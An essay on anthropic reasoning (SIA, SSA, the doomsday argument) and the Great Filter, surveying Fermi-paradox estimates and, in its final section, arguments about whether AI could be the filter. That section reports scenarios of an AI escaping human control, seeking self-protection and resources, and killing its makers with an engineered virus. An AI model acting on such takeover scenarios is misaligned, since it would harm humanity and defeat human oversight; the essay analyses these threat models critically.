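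The argument also needs a second assumption, which Gerig states openly. A universe with many civilisations contains many instances of you, some in room 7 and others in room 700,000, and he assumes that you are equally likely to be any of them. This is self-sampling again, applied to instances of oneself. Gerig thinks it avoids the reference class problem. If God had filled the later rooms with monkeys, you would only have to decide how likely a monkey is to be an instance of you. He considers this "much more palatable", but it is hard to see how anyone would work out that probability. He allows that the same possible person might have had different hair or been born on Jupiter, so the boundaries of "you" are about as uncertain as those of "observer".

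A supporter of SIA can reject the argument at an earlier step. SIA weights each hypothesis by its number of observers, whereas Gerig's formula uses only the probability that you exist at least once. In his crowded universe, there are 100,000 times as many people without the Devil as with him. SIA still applies that factor, so the odds on the Devil stay even. Gerig's result is therefore a problem for people who defend SIA by comparing possible people to a pool of volunteers, since a large enough population would include everyone in a finite pool, but it isn't a problem for SIA as a rule about counting observers.

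One answer changes gradually into the other. By Gerig's formula, if the universe without the Devil would contain one instance of you on average, the odds favour the Devil by only 1.6 to 1. If it would contain 1,000 instances, they favour him by about 1,000 to 1. The odds reach the full 100,000 to 1 only in a universe where you would almost certainly exist even if every civilisation stopped at ten people. Gerig acknowledges that his argument fails if the number of people who exist is always far below the number of possible people.

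### Simpson's urns

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) claims that the doomsday argument holds whether one accepts SIA or SSA. In his model, each civilisation is an urn and each person is a ball, numbered by order of birth. Someone pours all the urns into one large urn and draws one ball, which has the number $r$. We want to know how many balls were in the urn it came from.

One of his examples has 20 balls spread over ten urns, and the ball drawn is a 3. In one arrangement, five urns contain a ball numbered 3, and in another only one does, so the draw favours the first arrangement by 5 to 1. In general, an arrangement's probability becomes

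$$P(\text{arrangement} \mid r) \propto P(\text{arrangement}) \times \frac{\text{share of urns with at least } r \text{ balls}}{\text{average number of balls per urn}}.$$

Gerig and colleagues use this rule and add the condition that a civilisation must be large enough to contain someone of our rank.

Simpson derives it by holding the total number of balls, $T$, fixed and letting the number of urns vary. Since $T$ doesn't appear in the result, he then averages over all possible totals:

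$$P(N \mid r) = \int P(N \mid r,T)\,P(T)\,dT = P(N \mid r,T)\int P(T)\,dT = P(N \mid r,T).$$

Someone who accepts SIA will put more weight on large values of $T$. According to Simpson, this does not change the estimate of $N$, the size of our own civilisation, because a large total can consist of many small civilisations as easily as a few large ones.

The step is valid only if the probability of each total population is the same whether civilisations are small or large. Suppose there are 200 quadrillion people altogether, enough for a million civilisations of 200 billion people or a thousand civilisations of 200 trillion. Each civilisation contains one person with our rank, so there are a million such people if civilisations are small and a thousand if they are large. SIA therefore favours small civilisations by 1,000 to 1, as Simpson says. But the result changes if we hold the number of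 civilisations fixed instead of the total population.

| What the two theories have in common | Odds for small civilisations under SSA | Odds for small civilisations under SIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total number of people | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| The number of civilisations | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The two rules therefore agree in Simpson's analysis because of his prior. He treats the total population as independent of how large civilisations become, so he assumes that a universe of small civilisations has 1,000 times as many civilisations as a universe of large ones.

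That is hard to justify. The number of civilisations that reach our stage depends on how many planets are habitable and how often intelligent life evolves on them. Two theories can agree on both and differ only on whether civilisations survive the machines they build. There is no reason to think that lethal machines would accompany 1,000 times as many inhabited planets. Large civilisations might take over planets where others would have evolved, making civilisations rarer in a universe with large ones, but that claim needs a separate argument.

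The choice also determines Simpson's forecast. He assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a power law above some minimum and gives that minimum a Jeffreys prior. He finds that the probability of a total $N$ is proportional to $1/N^2$ for totals above our rank, which is Gott's rule. Assuming 140 million births a year, he gets a 13% chance that humanity ends before 2100, a risk of about 0.2% a year, and an even chance that it lasts another 700 years.

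If we apply SIA with a fixed number of civilisations and keep everything else the same, the division by the average size cancels, and the probability becomes proportional to $1/N$. This gives no forecast unless $N$ has an upper limit. With a rank of 100 billion and a limit of $10^{20}$ people, the chance that humanity's total stays below 20 times our rank is about 14%, compared with 95% under Simpson's rule.

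Simpson also objects that with a $1/N$ prior that stops at $10^{100}$, SIA makes every total up to that limit equally likely, which gives a 99% chance that the total is above $10^{98}$. He calls this pathological and says it leaves the data with little influence. But this distribution applies only to someone who doesn't yet know their rank. Learning that the rank is low restores the original prior and removes the concentration near the limit.

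### Conditioning on everything except who one is

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, tries to do without both sampling assumptions. His rule is to use everything you know, including every detail of your memories, except the fact that they are yours. The evidence is then only that someone with exactly these memories exists somewhere in the universe. The method is called "non-indexical" because it leaves out information about who, where or when one is, which philosophers call "indexical".

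In one of Neal's examples, between 1 and 20 people take part in an experiment, with every number equally likely. Each tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You get heads, tails, tails, and want to estimate how many people took part. If you use only the fact that somebody got this sequence, the probabilities range from 0.9% for one participant to 6.9% for twenty. But you also know that somebody with your age, hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding got it. If any one participant has a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of fitting that description, the chance that one of $n$ participants does is very close to $n\varepsilon$. The probability of $n$ participants is then $n/210$, which ranges from 0.5% to 9.5%. You would get the same answer by reasoning that you personally were more likely to be recruited for a larger experiment.

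The same method blocks the doomsday argument, because your memories include roughly when in human history you live. With many civilisations, the chance that someone has those memories depends on how many civilisations reach your birth rank, not on how long they last afterwards. If that number is fixed, our early position is no evidence about the share of civilisations that grow large.

Simpson thinks this kind of reasoning involves a fallacy. Suppose all you know about a lottery is that the numbers 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36 once came up. The more draws there have been, the more likely it is that this combination came up at some point. But someone picked out these numbers after they had come up, so it would be silly to infer that there have been many draws. Simpson argues that your memories and DNA are like those numbers, since whoever existed would have had some improbable set of memories.

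Neal's example of the sailor's child is a good reply to Simpson's objection, although Neal didn't write it as one. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child with him. He tosses a coin to decide. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guide to ports that he hasn't yet read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother knows whether he had another. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so she should give heads a probability of 1/3. Simpson's objection doesn't apply to her because she didn't pick herself out after the event.

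You know everything your mother knows, so Neal thinks you should agree with her, which means using your own existence as evidence. If you then discover that your city comes first in the guide, you learn that you would have been born either way, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. Learning a low birth rank has the same effect. A supporter of SSA could say that your mother existed before the toss and you didn't, but would have to explain why that lets two people with the same information give different odds.

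### When the universe contains copies of us

Neal's method usually gives the same answers as SIA, but only if the universe is too small to contain another person with exactly your memories. He estimates that a brain has about 100 billion neurons, which allows about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of memories if each neuron stores just one bit. Even a generous estimate puts the number of observers in the visible universe at only $10^{42}$. The whole universe would therefore have to be about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times larger than the visible part before you could expect a duplicate, because subtracting 42 from an exponent of 30 billion barely changes it.

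In a universe much larger than that, someone with your memories exists almost regardless of what else is true. Neal's method then stops favouring larger universes, but it also stops ordinary observations from counting as evidence. Somewhere, faulty equipment has given the wrong result to a person whose memories otherwise match yours, so the fact that someone remembers a result doesn't show that it is right.

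Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, examine this problem with a toy universe that goes through many cycles, each of them red or blue. One theory makes every cycle red, and the other makes only some of them red. We see red. If each cycle has a chance $p$ of containing observers, the probability that somebody sees red is

$$1-(1-p)^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of red cycles. This has the same form as Gerig's chance of existing, and it is close to 1 on both theories once $n$ is large. Seeing red then can't help us choose between the theories unless we add an assumption about which of the observers we are. If we are equally likely to be any observer at all, and one cycle in 100 is red on the second theory, seeing red favours the first theory by 100 to 1. If we are equally likely to be any observer who sees red, the two theories remain equally probable.

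If "red" means "early in a civilisation", this is the universal doomsday argument, which also works only if we could have been observers in a different position. Gerig's rule allows this because his instances of you can have different room numbers. If he had counted only instances who remember seeing a 7 on the door, being in room 7 would have been certain with or without the Devil. The table shows how, under each rule, being early affects the estimated share of civilisations that grow large, assuming the theories agree on the number of civilisations.

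| Rule | Universe too small to repeat you | Finite universe that repeats you many times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA, with all observers in the reference class | The share falls | The share falls |
| SIA | No change | No change |
| Gerig's pool of possible people | No change | The share falls |
| Neal's conditioning | No change | No change, but ordinary observations stop counting too |

Srednicki and Hartle argue that a theory of physics can't settle which observers we should treat ourselves as drawn from, so we have to assume an answer and test that assumption together with the theory. In earlier work they had claimed that no observations support the view that we are typical. Simpson replies that anyone can check this in a few minutes by comparing their blood type or country of birth with the world population. Most people will find they are fairly ordinary. But the doomsday argument needs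 us to be typical of a group that may include trillions of future people, and we can't compare ourselves with them.

### Infinitely many civilisations

In the infinite universe of Knobe and colleagues, the share of civilisations that grow large depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose an endless row of civilisations alternates between large and small. Counting along the row gives a share of 50%. But we could also list the same civilisations as one large, then nine small, and keep repeating that pattern. We would never run out of either kind, and every civilisation would appear exactly once, yet the share would be 10%.

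Knobe and colleagues count within an expanding sphere, which orders the count by location. They say the ratio settles to the same value wherever the sphere is centred, and that this value equals the probability given by quantum mechanics. This order is a natural choice, but it also depends on how one measures time. They measure time from the end of inflation in our own region, and at any such time the region is infinitely large. If one clock is used for the whole inflating universe, the volume at a given moment may be finite. A count up to that moment would include many recently formed regions, where civilisations have had less time to grow, so it could give a lower share.

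The sampling rules also need a way to count observers when there are infinitely many. *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* points out that a uniform probability can't be spread over an infinite set, because the total would be either infinity or zero instead of one. Leslie and Bostrom suggested giving each observer an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. Srednicki and Hartle instead use the fraction of regions of each kind, and their results hold only if the competing theories give those fractions definite values. SIA has a similar problem when both theories imply infinitely many observers, because neither total is larger. A supporter of SIA can compare the number of observers in a given volume, which restores the cancellation if civilisations are equally common on both theories, but this is also a choice about how to count.

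Simpson says that an infinite universe has no clear effect on his calculation, because each civilisation has a limited supply of usable energy and so can produce only finitely many people. But he averages size over all civilisations, and that average depends on the order in which they are counted, just as the share does.

Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life. He suspects that it will either disappear from a better theory or turn out not to matter, since it would be surprising if conclusions about our own neighbourhood depended on whether the universe was infinite or just extremely large. However, his method breaks down in any universe large enough to contain copies of us, even a finite one.

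## What does an empty sky add?

The night sky, like our birth rank, is evidence about how civilisations fare. Astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation, although one that spread through its galaxy and used most of its starlight should be visible from a great distance. There has also been plenty of time for one to reach us. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most estimates of the time needed to settle a galaxy are around ten million years, less than a thousandth of the age of the Milky Way.

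The economist Robin Hanson concluded in 1998 that at least one step between dead matter and visible colonisation must be extremely improbable, and he named this obstacle the Great Filter. If the filter is early, we have already passed the improbable steps, and the remaining ones may be fairly easy. If it is late, civilisations at our stage almost always fail to spread, perhaps because they destroy themselves or because they survive but stay at home.

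### Is most of the filter behind us?

Hanson's original scheme had eleven steps, starting with a suitable star and planet, followed by nine biological steps, and ending with a civilisation avoiding self-destruction. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, suppose that each step has a 1% chance of success, which makes the chance of passing all eleven $10^{-22}$. The observable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars, so we would expect about one civilisation to get through. In this example, ten of the steps are behind us, but a civilisation at our stage still has only a 1% chance of surviving, so even if most of the filter is behind us, our survival may still be unlikely.

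Fossils seem to offer a way to find out which steps were hard. Life appeared on Earth more than 3.8 billion years ago, fairly soon after there was liquid water, which suggests that life starts easily. Hanson's mathematics weakens this inference. If a step happens at an average rate $f$, the chance of completing it within time $t$ is

$$1-e^{-ft} \approx ft \quad \text{when } ft \text{ is small}.$$

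Everyone who studies their own planet's fossils lives on one of the rare planets where several such steps all finished in time. On those planets, each step takes about equally long, however hard it is. A step that normally needs 30 billion years and one that normally needs 30 trillion would therefore look the same in the fossil record.

Finding a second, independent origin of life would tell us more. Bostrom has written that he hopes Mars is lifeless, because if life had started twice in one solar system, its origin could hardly be the improbable step. That would make a late filter more likely, but our past would still contain several other candidates for the improbable step. Wilman and colleagues report that the most common suggestion is the origin of complex cells, from which all plants, animals and fungi descend, though some biologists doubt it was so improbable.

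### Grace's three worlds

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA favours a late filter even without fossil evidence. She imagined a universe with three planets and three stages of development, where we are at the middle stage. The filter is equally likely beforehand to be in any of three places. She assumed that one planet reaches the last stage wherever the filter is, because we see nobody out there but have no proof that success is impossible.

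| Position of the filter | Planets that reach the first stage | Our stage | The last stage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

We count one observer for each planet at each stage it reaches. SIA weights the three worlds by their populations, so the odds become 3:5:7. We then learn that we are at the middle stage, which contains 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of the observers in the respective worlds. Multiplying the weights by these fractions gives odds of 1:1:3, so the probability of a late filter rises from one third to three fifths. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be enormous.

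SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument because every possible future contains exactly one person with our birth rank. It predicts failure here because Grace's worlds differ in how many civilisations reach *our* stage, and SIA favours worlds with more of them. The empty sky limits how many can reach the last stage, so a universe can contain many civilisations like ours only if nearly all of them get no further. SIA left the share that grow large unchanged when competing theories agreed on the number of civilisations at our stage, but here they agree on the number that succeed.

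Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily avoid the conclusion. Grace found that SSA also favours a late filter, because a larger fraction of all observers are at our stage if the filter is late. In her small example, SSA gives odds of 35:21:45, so a late filter has a probability of about 45%. If the one successful planet has vastly more inhabitants than the others, the total population is nearly the same in all three worlds, and SSA also gives 1:1:3. This requires a reference class that includes the inhabitants of successful civilisations.

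### A hundred million to one

An invented example with larger numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion planets and there are two hypotheses.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planets that reach our stage | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1 in $10^4$ |
| Average number per galaxy | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Civilisations at our stage that expand | 1 in 10 | 1 in $10^9$ |
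| Average number of expanders per galaxy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Expanders are equally rare on both hypotheses, so seeing none doesn't help us choose between them. But a late filter allows $10^8$ times as many civilisations at our stage, and SIA favours it by that factor. If the two hypotheses start with equal probabilities, our chance of expanding drops from about 5% to two in a billion. Even if a late filter had only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, the odds become 100 to 1 in its favour, and our chance of expanding is about 0.1%. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the evidence favours a late filter by about 100,000 to 1 if the size ratio $R$ is a million, and by nearly $10^8$ to 1 if $R$ is extremely large.

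The sky could look empty even if there were ten million civilisations. If each is detectable for a thousand years, and they are spread over ten billion years, about one is detectable at any time. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that radiation like ours could be detected from only about 60 light-years away. The example also assumes that nobody travels between galaxies. If some civilisations do, there must be fewer expanders under both hypotheses to fit what we see, but reducing both numbers by the same factor leaves the hundred million unchanged.

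Grace's model leaves out two things that could change the answer. One is the size of the universe. If universes with an early filter tended to have more planets, they could contain as many civilisations at our stage as universes with a late filter, and SIA would no longer make a late filter more likely. But it is hard to see why universes with an early filter would have more planets.

The other is time. If life everywhere takes about as long as it did here and nothing stops it afterwards, the galaxy could be full of civilisations at our stage, none of which has had time to spread. SIA also favours this universe, which has no filter ahead. Within a single galaxy, this requires a remarkable coincidence, because all the civilisations have to arrive within about ten million years of each other. It requires much less of a coincidence between distant galaxies, where travel takes billions of years.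 Any serious estimate therefore needs a model of when civilisations appear and how fast they spread.

### Is an empty sky surprising?

The filter is a puzzle only if we had reason to expect other civilisations, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that we had much less reason than people usually think. The Drake equation is the standard way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor, even though some are almost completely unknown.

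"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simplified example to show why uncertainty about each factor matters. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if each factor is drawn at random from its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but the number is often far lower because a few small factors can make the product tiny.

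The real uncertainty is much wider. Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of how often life begins could reasonably differ by 200 orders of magnitude. Combining this range with narrower ones for the other factors gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but also a 52% chance that we are alone in it and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The researchers then add several kinds of evidence, one at a time.

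| Evidence added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median share of suitable planets with life | Median detectable lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| Nobody within 60 light-years | 57% | 42% | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ | 900,000 years |
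| No settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ | 1 million years |

In the last two columns, the estimate for the origin of life falls by up to 37 orders of magnitude, while the estimate of how long civilisations last hardly changes. An empty sky mostly lowers our estimates of the factors we knew least about, and the origin of life is by far the least certain. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an empty sky is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. This holds unless our uncertainty about the past steps is less than seven orders of magnitude, or the chance of becoming detectable is also extremely uncertain.

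They also point out that a late filter could explain the empty sky by itself only if it stopped nearly every civilisation. If civilisations were common and 99% of them destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still be numerous. Many proposed filters have trouble meeting this requirement. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests falling birth rates as a filter, and forecasts that a long-run average of 1.35 children per woman would leave about 10,000 people by the year 3000. But groups that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population, so low fertility seems unlikely to stop nearly every civilisation.

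None of these calculations counts our own existence as evidence about how common life is. SIA does, and this reverses the result. A universe where one suitable planet in 10,000 has life gets more than $10^{33}$ times as much weight as one where the share is $3 \times 10^{-38}$, because it has that many more civilisations like ours. The rare-life explanation then needs extremely strong evidence from elsewhere to remain plausible, and a late filter becomes a plausible explanation again. Turchin's *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* describes another way life could be common under SIA. If living material can travel between stars, a single origin could seed billions of planets, so SIA favours universes where this happens, even if life almost never starts from nothing.

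So people who agree about all the astronomy can still reach opposite conclusions about where the filter is. Sandberg and colleagues' result fits a version of SSA whose reference class contains only observers in our own position, but not SIA or a version of SSA whose reference class includes the inhabitants of successful civilisations.

### Do expanding civilisations leave room for latecomers?

Hanson later developed a model in which expanding civilisations explain why we see nobody. It starts with the hard steps that Carter described in 1983. *Robin Hanson's Grabby Aliens Model Explained Part 1* describes these as difficult phases that life must go through before a civilisation can appear, such as the emergence of the first molecules that copy themselves. The chance of completing $n$ such steps by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten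 times as long is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

Small, dim stars can burn for up to 20 trillion years, compared with about 10 billion for the Sun. If their planets can support life, most civilisations should appear around them in the distant future, which would make ours very early.

Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early by proposing a deadline for new civilisations. "Loud" civilisations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear under an empty sky. The late civilisations that would have made us unusual therefore never exist, and those that do see an empty sky all appear early, as we did.

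The model also explains why we don't see the expanders coming. If they travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, they arrive not long after their light does, so few newcomers see them approach. In *An Adventure*, a blog post announcing the work, Hanson writes that they "probably control over a third of the universe now". On this view, the sky can look empty even if there has been a great deal of successful expansion, because most of it is too far away for us to see yet.

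We can't infer from this how likely a civilisation like ours is to expand. If the chance is $p$, there are on average $1/p$ civilisations at our stage for every one that becomes loud. A thousand loud civilisations might come from 2,000 at our stage if half become loud, or from a billion if one in a million does. Hanson and colleagues note that, for a given number of loud civilisations, a higher $p$ means that quiet ones are rarer. Choosing between the two cases requires a sampling rule or independent evidence about $p$.

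### Olson and Ord's estimate of survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use SIA. In their model, civilisations reach our stage at a rate $\gamma$, and a share $q$ of them go on to expand in all directions at a speed $v$, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Expanders appear at random places and never stop unless they meet each other or the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. The fraction of space that is still unoccupied today is then

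$$e^{-\gamma q v^3 s},$$

where $s$ is a constant that depends on the history of the universe and on when habitable planets formed.

A new civilisation like ours can appear only in unoccupied space, so SIA weights each possible universe by $\gamma$ times this fraction. Nobody knows $\gamma$ to within dozens of orders of magnitude. Olson and Ord therefore make every order of magnitude equally likely, which means a prior proportional to $1/\gamma$. Adding up over all possible rates gives

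$$\int_0^\infty \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma}\, e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{q\,v^3 s}.$$

One should divide any prior for $q$ by $q$ and any prior for $v$ by $v^3$, then rescale. If civilisations are half as likely to expand, twice as many can reach our stage before the same fraction of space is filled, and under SIA those extra civilisations are evidence for the smaller $q$.

This correction to $q$ is almost the same as the one SSA gave in the universal doomsday argument. If every value of $q$ from one in a billion to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average falls from 50% to 4.8%, as it did there for a size ratio of a billion. The answer again depends heavily on the prior for values of $q$ near zero. The correction levels off only when expansion is so improbable that expanders couldn't fill much of space even at the highest rate $\gamma$ considered possible.

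Olson and Ord also split $q$ into separate challenges that every civilisation has to pass. If the priors are independent, each challenge gets the same correction, so all universal risks look worse. If expansion is possible only after a singularity, our estimates fall for both the share of civilisations that reach a singularity and the share of those that then expand, provided we were unsure of both. As with birth ranks, the calculation gives no reason to suspect a singularity rather than some other obstacle. A civilisation that chooses not to expand also counts as a failure, however long it survives.

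Searching the sky more carefully would not change the estimate of $q$, even if we found expanders. The number of expanders depends on the product $\gamma q$, so counting them can't distinguish a low rate with a high chance of success from a high rate with a low chance. In this model, if humanity itself began to expand, that would restore the original prior, but we would no longer need the forecast by then.

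### A test with fast spacecraft

Olson and Ord suggest that SIA can be tested through its prediction about speed. If we initially think that the fastest practical expansion is equally likely to be at 10% or 90% of the speed of light, dividing by $v^3$ favours the slower speed by 729 to 1. They therefore expect projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send tiny probes at 20% of the speed of light, to run into unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds start to look practical, they say, this would also discredit the prediction of greater danger to humanity, because both predictions follow from the same reasoning.

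The test is weaker than it looks, because searches of the sky *do* affect the estimate of speed. Slow expanders should be visible long before they arrive, so not finding any counts against low speeds. If a search would have detected a fraction $k$ of all the expanders whose light has reached us, and it finds none, the prior for $v$ should be divided by

$$v^3 + k(1-v^3)$$

instead of $v^3$. A perfect search removes the preference for low speeds completely. Even one that would have caught only 1% of expanders cuts the odds from 729 to 1 to about 67 to 1, and one that would have caught half of them cuts the odds to less than 2 to 1.

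Olson and Ord leave open how good existing searches are. If the searches are good, SIA predicts little about speed but gives the same pessimistic estimate of $q$. Fast spacecraft would then be almost no evidence about our chances of survival.

### How common are the expanders?

Two other estimates mainly concern how crowded the universe is. Finnveden (2019) started with priors similar to those of Sandberg and colleagues, assumed that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, and combined SIA with the fact that nobody has reached our galaxy. On average, other civilisations would have taken about 95% of the space we could reach by the time we got there. They would eventually take about two thirds of the remaining 5% if we did not expand into it.

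Those figures leave out scenarios where expansion is extraordinarily unlikely, so they don't estimate our chance of survival. Finnveden acknowledges that SIA puts a great deal of weight on a late filter, but he excludes these scenarios because his question is how much our actions could affect the distant future. Within the remaining range, the total number of expanders depends little on where the filter is, because if expansion is ten times less likely, SIA implies about ten times as many civilisations.

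Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, compares the sampling rules. His model includes the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, what share of civilisations expand, and how fast they expand. His evidence is that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that will be habitable for a total of about 5.5 billion years, and that we see no expanding civilisations.

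| Estimate | Sampling rule | Main assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olson and Ord | SIA | Every order of magnitude equally likely for the rate of civilisations | The prior for the share that expand is divided by that share |
| Finnveden | SIA | Expansion at 80% of light speed, very small shares excluded | Others have already taken 95% of the space we reach |
| Cook | SIA | At least 1% of civilisations expand | Almost certainly many expanders in the region we could affect |
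| Cook | SSA, counting only civilisations that haven't expanded | The same priors | About an 85% chance of no expanders there |

The last two rows use the same model and evidence, so the disagreement comes from the sampling rule. Cook points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the last row's rule but concluded that expanders are common. He suspects an error in their paper, but says his own result depends on whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable. If they definitely are, the deadline helps explain why we are early, and SSA favours expanders. If they aren't, we are not especially early, so there is less for a deadline to explain.

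Cook simulated a million worlds. In the one that made our evidence most likely, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours expand. A region the size of the observable universe produces some 7,000 expanders, which implies about 280,000 civilisations at our stage. Expanders already occupy 22% of space, but we would typically have to wait 1.5 billion years to see one.

Cook's prior rules out any share below 1%, and we would expect a rule that favours low shares to give a figure near the bottom of the allowed range, so it would be a mistake to treat 2.5% as a measurement of our prospects. Applying Olson and Ord's correction to his prior lowers the average share from about 52% to 24%, and the median to about 13%. Without the 1% limit, which removes less than 1% of the original prior, the corrected average would fall to about 8% and the median to 0.03%.

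### Expansion that we couldn't see

All these estimates assume that expanders either make themselves visible or prevent new civilisations from appearing in the space they occupy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty sky suggests loud galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. One way to check could be to look for alien artefacts closer to Earth, for example in detailed images of the Moon.

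The quiet machines can't be seen from a distance, but if they use every planet they find for their own purposes, they prevent later civilisations from appearing. Our existence is then still evidence that they haven't arrived here, and Olson and Ord's correction applies. If they leave inhabited planets alone, they affect neither what we see nor how many civilisations reach our stage, so they could be common without changing any of the estimates.

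A civilisation of this kind could still contain many observers, which is what matters for birth ranks. If its machines are observers in our reference class, then under SSA our early position is evidence against there being many such civilisations, even though the empty sky is not.

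## Could machine intelligence be what stops civilisations?

Machines able to destroy a civilisation could probably also spread through space, and we would then expect to see them. This counts against a popular candidate for a late filter, machines that turn on their makers. Katja Grace made this argument in her 2010 post *SIA says AI is no big threat*, which considers an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control and rearranges all the matter it can reach. Lifeless matter on the AI's home planet has given rise to something that spreads visibly through space, so the planet has passed the entire Great Filter, whether or not the AI's makers are still alive.

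Hanson made the same point in passing, which prompted Gregory Lewis to write *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis adds that two common worries conflict, one about a filter ahead of us and the other about expanding machines. If the filter is ahead, there may have been many civilisations like ours, but hardly any can have ended in such machines. Someone who thinks the machines are the main danger should therefore conclude that civilisations like ours are rare and that most of the filter is behind us.

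How strong this evidence is depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose that an average of $\lambda$ civilisations have reached our stage close enough and long enough ago for us to see what became of them. Expanding machines replace a share $d$ of them, and another share $s$ expand under their makers' control. If we would notice either kind, and civilisations arise independently, the chance of an empty sky is

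$$e^{-\lambda(d+s)}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 10 and half of all civilisations end in expanding machines, the chance of an empty sky is at most 0.7%. If $\lambda$ is ten million, the chance is less than 5% unless $d+s$ is below about 3 in 10 million. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the chance is 99% even if machines replace every civilisation. The calculation needs no sampling rule, as long as expanders travel slowly enough for us to see them before they arrive.

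Only the sum of $d$ and $s$ affects the result, so an empty sky is equally strong evidence against makers who expand successfully and against machines that kill their makers. We can't infer from it which is more common.

The post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* turns the argument into a dilemma. An AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before a civilisation can build one. If building one is easy, we are nearly there, and the filter must be behind us. This reasoning depends largely on the assumption that colonisation would be easy for an AI. A civilisation might build an AI without much trouble and still find travel between stars nearly impossible.

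### What happens to the machines afterwards?

Two recent papers nevertheless propose AI as the filter. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, argues partly by elimination. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. He thinks climate change is slow enough for a technological species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and we have already survived decades with them. That leaves technologies that are harder to control, and he considers AI the best candidate.

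Bailey's mechanism is competition between two intelligent species. When modern humans met Neanderthals, only one species survived, and he suspects that only one intelligent species can be dominant. He doesn't think greater intelligence would make machines friendly, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever their goals, machines would probably find it useful to protect themselves, gather resources and improve their own design. Bailey gives no figure for how long a civilisation lasts once it has built such machines.

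He also appeals to the doomsday argument, comparing a total of 100 billion people with an expansion to $10^{18}$. Starting from even odds, he calculates about a one in 1,000 chance of expansion, but he uses $10^{14}$ for the larger total. With $10^{18}$, the chance is about one in ten million. Neither figure is evidence that the danger is AI rather than something else.

Bailey's machines could still exist, but they would have to be hard to detect. That is hard to reconcile with his mechanism, because machines that gather as many resources as they can should be easy to see. He suggests that the filter might be machines from another civilisation, which roam the cosmos and destroy any biological rivals that reveal themselves. An advantage over most late filters is that civilisations wouldn't all have to fail independently, because a single early one could stop all the rest. A reader of *UFAI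 cannot be the Great Filter*, the forum version of Lewis's essay, imagines something similar, with hidden outposts deep in the crust of every planet. But these machines would have to be almost everywhere, stay invisible, and leave young civilisations alone until they became a threat.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that AI improves quickly because it mostly needs data and computing power, while settling other planets takes many decades or centuries. Garrett thinks this will be true of every technical civilisation, so each will develop superintelligent AI while all its people still live on one planet. Rival groups might let AI control their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers waste energy and space, and release an engineered virus to kill them.

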